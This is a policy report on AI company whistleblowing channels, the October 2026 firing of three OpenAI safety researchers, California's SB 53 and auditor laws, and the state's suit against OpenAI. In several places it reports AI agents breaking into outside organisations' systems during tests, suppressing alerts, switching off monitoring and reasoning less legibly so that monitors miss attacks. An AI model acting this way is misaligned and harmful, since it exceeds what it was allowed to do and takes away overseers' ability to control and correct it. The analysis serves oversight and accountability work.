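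Google's column comes almost entirely from its answers to the Future of Life Institute, as do Anthropic's entries on retaliation and outside recipients. As Google describes it, its process has the strictest time limits, with an outcome due within 90 days and a right to go to regulators if the company misses its deadlines. Google described its policy as public and cited its code of conduct, but its detailed whistleblowing policies are internal, so outsiders can't check its answers. AIWI counts Google DeepMind among the companies that have not published their policies.

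Anthropic's published policy is narrower than OpenAI's. AIWI notes that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. The published policy seems to let outside research partners and evaluators use the reporting channel. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more channels for employees, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

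OpenAI also told the institute that it broadly protects disclosures to outsiders, but it mentioned only government agencies in its explanatory note. Its 2026 policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. The authorities to which staff may always report do not include journalists or outside evaluators.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

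Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had earlier led a 2025 paper that urged developers to keep models' chains of thought readable. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed.

In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal urging companies not to build models this way. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

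METR had brought Greenblatt into its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that work. The two communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October.

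The researchers say they received no written explanation, and each describes a different spoken one. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

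Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work and says she asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, one of its research leaders denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)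 noted that the company did not give more specific reasons.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after a leak investigation and that some of them had used Signal, which OpenAI had not approved. They disagree about whether any of the three gave away confidential information. All three deny it, and Greenblatt specifically denies giving any to The Information. OpenAI's October statements did not name a document, a recipient or a date.

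The disappearing messages don't settle the matter. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% suspicion that a particular researcher leaked, and thinks that 90% of leakers would use disappearing messages. If 60% of innocent researchers use them too, finding them raises the suspicion only to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

If only 10% of innocent researchers use disappearing messages, the suspicion rises to 50%. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which would make the first case the better comparison. But the deleted messages might also have cleared the researchers, and neither side can produce them now.

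Some evidence goes against the claim that OpenAI was punishing criticism. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had publicly written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI had apparently tolerated both posts. A company may also have legal reasons not to publish accusations against former staff.

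If the three's account is correct, those reasons do not explain why OpenAI refused to give them a written explanation privately. The public evidence does not show that the official reason was a pretext. But OpenAI has the records of its investigation, and its general statements give outsiders little reason to take its side.

The members of Congress asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin gives 13 November as the deadline for answers to the letter's 11 sets of questions.

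### When telling an evaluator is a leak

A company that gives an outsider access usually approves that person for a particular purpose. Greenblatt was helping METR examine OpenAI's logs while also working for Redwood and campaigning for an industry-wide agreement on readable reasoning. An OpenAI employee might have been allowed to discuss the Hugging Face logs with him but not the design of the next model.

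Suppose an engineer is helping an approved evaluator find out why a monitor missed an attack. If she explains on the company's Slack which alert failed, she is doing her job. If she sends the same explanation by Signal, the information and the recipient are still permitted, but the channel is forbidden and the company has no record of what she said. Even on Slack, a full explanation could be a leak if the monitor failed because a new kind of model writes down less of its reasoning, since the explanation may reveal how the model works.

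In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, separates trade secrets, which would help another company copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. Under this distinction, the engineer could tell the evaluator how often the monitor now fails but not how to build the model.

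The distinction does not always work, because even a bare statement that a new technique makes models stronger but harder to monitor gives rivals a reason to look for it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report "confused" but worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. In such a case, secrecy might help safety as well as profits. But companies can't make the kind of agreement Balesni and Greenblatt wanted, to avoid a dangerous design, if nobody may discuss the design outside the company building it.

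Anthropic's rule puts model architecture and certain other subjects off limits to METR. It is clearer because an employee can follow it without guessing, but it would have kept METR from learning the details of the designs that worried the OpenAI researchers. A possible compromise is to let one named evaluator hear about a design in a secure room and publish only a judgement on whether people can still monitor the model.

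The three researchers asked OpenAI to state how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess." The November agreements met only part of this request, by limiting which staff the assessors may talk to. A fuller rule would list the approved people, subjects and channels in advance, and make a warning the response to a first mistake made in good faith. If Wang's account is right, her colleagues would learn from her dismissal to keep quiet about emails they open by mistake.

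### What each recipient can do

Imagine an engineer who believes her company will release a model next week without finishing a promised test for help with biological weapons.

Her manager can act fastest, perhaps by running the test tomorrow, but may have set the deadline or may lack the authority to move it. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring apparently faced the same problem at a higher level.

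Unlike the manager, the board can order the executives to wait, but it has to hear about the problem first. At OpenAI, the compliance team decides whether a safety concern goes to the board's committee. If Aschenbrenner's account is true, it would also discourage others from writing to the board directly.

An outside evaluator can judge whether the missing test matters and ask the company for its records. If the company does not produce them, an evaluator with the right to publish can tell the public, but none of these steps stops the release. The evaluator could apparently also use Anthropic's reporting channel to report a breach of the company's own policy, but would still have to avoid identifying the engineer through the details of the report.

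Regulators can demand records and go to court, though usually not within a week. OpenAI's policy allows an employee to contact a regulator without telling the company, and gives the California attorney general's hotline as an example. ITPro reports that the attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and what he called a wider "loss of control". Members of Congress can ask questions publicly, as they did after the dismissals, but a company does not have to answer a letter from an individual member. How far the law protects an employee depends on where she works and what she reports.

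The press can pressure a company within days, as OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements showed. But a journalist can't order a test and may need someone else's help to judge the technical claim. The engineer would also take the largest risk by going to the press. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct, and its EU appendix says public disclosure may be protected only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public.

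### Whether staff trust the channels

AIWI has interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies. Its *AI Companies* reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal reporting.

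AIWI's findings show that distrust exists in these companies but not how common it is, because AIWI does not say how many people it questioned or give any percentages. People who agree to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers are also probably more worried than their colleagues, and AIWI campaigns for stronger reporting systems.

The companies could use a cheap, anonymous survey to find out how many employees trust their hotlines. If 100 randomly chosen employees all answered, the survey would measure that share to within about 10 percentage points. According to AIWI, no major AI company publishes figures on how well its reporting system works. The number of reports would be hard to interpret alone, because few reports could mean that staff have few concerns or that they don't trust the hotline. AIWI suggests also publishing the share of reports made anonymously and the share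 of reporters who later left the company.

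## What laws require of testing, security and staff reporting

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers outside testing, the security of model weights and staff reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. On testing and security, it mainly requires the largest developers to publish their own rules and follow them. It also gives some employees new rights to report dangers.

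### The companies and dangers that SB 53 covers

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations *C* needed for training as

*C* ≈ 6 · *N* · *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each fragment, and *N* then counts only those.)

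A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same casualty and damage figures.

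Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the revenue test because a small company can also build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the final votes. The governor's expert group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The objection is right about the danger, but the legislature wanted to spare smaller companies the expense. Starting by January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

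### Disclosure of outside assessments

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

Neither rule requires a company to let outside evaluators in, so a company that used none could report that truthfully and still comply. The report also does not have to include how long evaluators had or how much access they were given. An evaluation that lasted 15 days with access to early checkpoints could therefore look much the same in the report as one that lasted two months with access to the training records.

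The law has more force if a company's framework promises a test, because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. It could do so if, for example, a company wrote that an outside body would test every new model for biological risks and then released one untested. A company could avoid this by making a vaguer promise, but it would have to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and justify it, so readers would see that the promise had been weakened.

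A company doesn't have to publish a report on models it uses only internally. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments for internal models public.

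The same business groups worried that this would put sensitive information about several companies in one government office, where criminals or foreign spies might steal it. That is a real danger, although a summary is much less useful to a thief than the weights. The law requires the office to limit access to staff who need it.

SB 53 is stricter about redactions than most contracts between developers and evaluators. A developer may remove text from its public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with another law. But it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether the developer removed text for a permitted reason or to avoid embarrassment.

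### A theft that need not be reported

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard, such as one of RAND's security levels, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak protections. But customers and journalists could then compare those protections with a rival's.

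Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model and used it quietly, SB 53 would probably not require the developer to tell anyone.

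In the last round of amendments, the legislature narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. Companies therefore don't have to report every failed intrusion, but the change seems a mistake for stolen weights, because a warning is most useful before the thief has done any harm. It also means the state's annual incident reports, due from 2027, will not count every theft.

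### Which employees may report

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such a person for reporting, or use a contract to prevent the report, if she has reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
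- the company has broken the law's rules on frameworks, reports and incidents.

A covered employee can report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send the person who reported a monthly update. Every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. For reports that SB 53 covers, this should give OpenAI's staff the guaranteed route to the board that the company's own policy lacks.

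If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and may recover her legal fees. If she was dismissed, for example, and shows that her report probably contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden helps the employee a good deal because companies usually hold most of the records. A judge can also grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence.

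An engineer who makes training software run faster may see the same danger, but she is probably not a covered employee. An older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, still protects her if she reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law, but it may not protect her if she reports a danger that the law permits.

### Rules in Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act requires more than disclosure. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, companies that provide these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and their physical infrastructure.

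A company can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that it complies. Signatories must usually have independent external evaluators test a new model. The main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for companies that searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Signatories must also set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Read strictly, this covers more attackers than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which leaves out the insiders with the most access.

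The Code treats theft of weights differently from SB 53. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including the copying of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. But the Code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still follow the Act and show in some other way that they do.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which would go beyond both laws. A committee version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The California State Assembly chose that date to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final amendments removed the audits.

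| Rule | Main duty | Who is covered | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and follow it; disclose outside assessments; report incidents; protect covered employees | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
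| EU Code of Practice | Use external evaluators in most cases; set a security goal | Companies that sign | July 2025 | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Provide reporting channels; do not retaliate | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors | August 2026 for the AI Act | Set by each member state |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish safety measures; report incidents within 72 hours | Large developers of frontier models | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
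| SB 813 (California) | Meet the state's criteria for an "independent verification organization" | Auditors that apply for the title | January 2027 | Suspension or loss of the title |
| AB 1405 (California) | Register with the state; stay independent of the audited company | Anyone who carries out a "covered AI audit" in California | January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

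The maximum fines differ greatly for the biggest companies. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, while California's $1 million is 0.005%. The company takes in about $385 million a week. Only part of that depends on any one model, but if the company broke its framework to release a model a week early, it could easily earn more than California's fine. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million, which would hardly have changed this calculation.

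The business groups objected that the fine could be too high, because a company might have to pay $1 million for a paperwork error. But $1 million is the maximum, and SB 53 makes the amount depend on how serious the violation is. The groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and argued that 15 days may be too short to establish the facts of an incident. The law answers most of that last complaint by letting a developer amend its first report.

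### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The article quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry can't be left "to simply grade its own homework". The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, noted that late amendments had made it explicit in SB 813 that audits are not required and had removed a proposed state commission on AI standards.

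The two laws instead regulate the auditors. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to affect its objectivity, and may not assess its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. An engineer who left OpenAI's monitoring team in March could not audit that team's work until the following March. Each audit report must describe its limits and whether the company followed its own safety standards, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

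A "covered AI audit" examines the controls or processes that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether Anthropic had followed its SB 53 framework would presumably count. Measuring the length of tasks a model can complete probably would not, so much of METR's and the British institute's work may fall outside both laws.

SB 813 gives companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The meaning of that phrase is unclear, but Mondaq suggests that a court might count an audit in the company's favour.

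On 18 September, Newsom ordered state officials to speed up both laws. Auditors should be able to see the criteria for the SB 813 title by 1 May 2027, and the state should open its register the same year, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December for the register. The order also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, including evaluators based inside AI companies, independent checks of SB 53 frameworks, a government-verified "kill switch", and a duty to report losses of control. The reporting duty would fill one of the gaps in SB 53.

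### An engineer's warning when no law has been broken

An engineer who works on biological safeguards might believe that a model her company plans to release next month could help a small group produce a dangerous virus. The company might have followed its framework, published everything it had to and judged the risk differently.

SB 53 lets her report this even though the company has broken no law. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and could reach the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Test results showing that novices had completed most of the necessary steps might meet this standard, but a vague fear about AI would not. She can go to the attorney general or a federal authority without telling her manager first. To use the anonymous internal channel, she needs only a good-faith belief.

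If she were a contractor doing the same work, SB 53 would not protect her. The bill originally covered contractors, but the legislature removed them in the final amendments. The company could end her contract the day after her report, and she would have to seek protection under another law.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers employees, self-employed people and the staff of contractors. It protects reports of breaches of EU law, including suspected and very likely future ones, but not reports of dangers that break no law. However, the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad, so an engineer working in the EU could often argue that a serious danger was evidence of a breach. She could report it inside the company or to the authorities. She could go public if they had failed to act in time, or if there was an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

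The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress (S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House), would protect employees and independent contractors. It would cover reports that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had not broken a law.

| | SB 53 | EU rules | S.1792, if passed |
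|---|---|---|---|
| Does a lawful danger count? | Yes, if it is specific, substantial and catastrophic | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach as well | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly |
| Who may hear the report? | The attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | The company's channel, national authorities, EU bodies | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, people inside the company who can act |
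| May she go to the press? | No protection | Yes, in limited cases | No protection |
| What if she is a contractor? | No protection | Same protection | Same protection |

Like contractors, outside evaluators are not the developer's employees, so SB 53 does not protect them. METR's researchers at Anthropic, for example, would have no protection under the law if the company ended their access because of a report.

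### The case for and against wider protection

The business groups argued that California's existing whistleblower laws were enough. Those laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, which is a fairly clear standard, whereas researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. Under SB 53, a company may have to tolerate a report that its other experts think is wrong, and the report may contain valuable secrets.

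SB 53 limits the loss of secrets by restricting who can receive reports. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to other parts of government, but they must first consider the risk to trade secrets, and reports from covered employees are exempt from the public records law. Extending this system to contractors would let more people report without adding any recipients. It would also protect people who often see different problems than employees do, such as those who write and grade training examples. The reasons for excluding contractors look weak, unless the legislature had to remove them to get the bill passed.

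Protecting staff who talk to the press is harder to defend in an ordinary safety dispute, because the company can't recover a secret after publication. The EU protects them when authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, which seems reasonable. This gives the government a reason to answer reports promptly and gives staff another way to raise the concern if it doesn't.

### Mandatory audits, their cost and their independence

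SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but doesn't provide for anyone to check whether it does. The attorney general can sue over a violation but has to find out about it first. A required audit would fill this gap. Anthropic's policy already calls for a yearly outside check of whether the company followed its main procedures.

The cost would be modest for these companies. The roughly $400,000 in free credits that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation would be 0.08% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large. Even an audit costing ten times as much would take less than 1%. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger constraint than money, as the companies' small evaluation teams show. Suddenly requiring every developer to be audited might lead to hurried audits by firms that had never tested a frontier model.

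The same free credits illustrate auditor capture, in which an auditor comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. An auditor will find it awkward to criticize a company that chose it, pays it and can replace it the next year. SB 813 could make this worse, because an audit may help a company in court, which gives companies more reason to hire a lenient auditor. The laws' independence rules should help, as should the requirement that organizations with the SB 813 title report their funding. A stronger remedy would be to have developers pay into a fund and the state assign the auditors.

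Requiring companies to be audited against their own frameworks might also encourage vaguer frameworks, because a company with strict rules is more likely to fail than one whose rules promise little. The audit would need at least a few fixed requirements, such as a minimum testing period and a minimum level of weight security. SB 813 originally provided for state standards of this kind, but the legislature removed them in August. A mandatory audit seems worth having if a public body sets those minimum requirements and assigns the auditor.

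### California's suit against OpenAI

The first big legal case over a failed safety test relies mainly on law much older than SB 53. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, but none under SB 53 itself.

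California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Public nuisance, defined in sections 3479 and 3480 of the Civil Code, covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society.

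SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the main claim. The July attack did not kill or injure anyone, so it would not be a critical safety incident under the loss-of-control part of the definition. It might qualify under another part, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But the state would have to show that the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. Bonta may still be able to use SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

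The complaint cites more than 80 times that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing. This figure counts reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. One incident it describes is access in June to non-public data on Australian government websites. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cited OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring.

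The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI companies, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. The more important demands are that the court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change testing could set binding conditions for tests, which SB 53 does not do.

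CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company has a point, since Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during tests. But other companies' failures would not excuse OpenAI's, and the missed warnings before the July attack give Bonta a stronger case against OpenAI in particular. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

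Much of the evidence in the complaint comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less, which would hurt anyone who relies on incident reports. A court could reduce that danger by giving smaller penalties to developers that disclose promptly. Publishing less also carries legal risk, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency as well.

### State laws, federal proposals and the White House Accord

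Most parties to the debate say they prefer national rules. The Business Software Alliance opposed California's two auditing laws partly because they could add to a patchwork of standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the laws but urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements. Newsom has also called for national regulation.

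A single federal law could save companies from reporting the same incident on three different schedules. It could also give an engineer in Texas the same protection as one in San Francisco. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

But Congress has passed no such law. Proposals such as the draft Great American AI Act are not binding unless Congress adopts them, and Executive Order 14409 leaves early government access to new models voluntary. In 2025, President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. Removing those laws now would leave developers with fewer binding rules. Anthropic made a similar point when it supported SB 53, telling legislators that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that without a common legal minimum, companies might cut back on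 safety and disclosure to keep up with competitors.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is not a substitute for legislation because it creates no legal obligations of its own. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a "joint commitment" and "statement of principles" under which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily accept "robust internal controls".

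A company that signed the Accord and ignored it might still face legal consequences. Bonta's suit treats OpenAI's public safety promises as deceptive business practices, and a state could make the same argument about a promise made in the Accord. The outcome would depend on state consumer law and on whether the court found the promise definite enough to mislead someone. Such a suit would not protect the employee who revealed the breach. S.1792 would protect that employee, but if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
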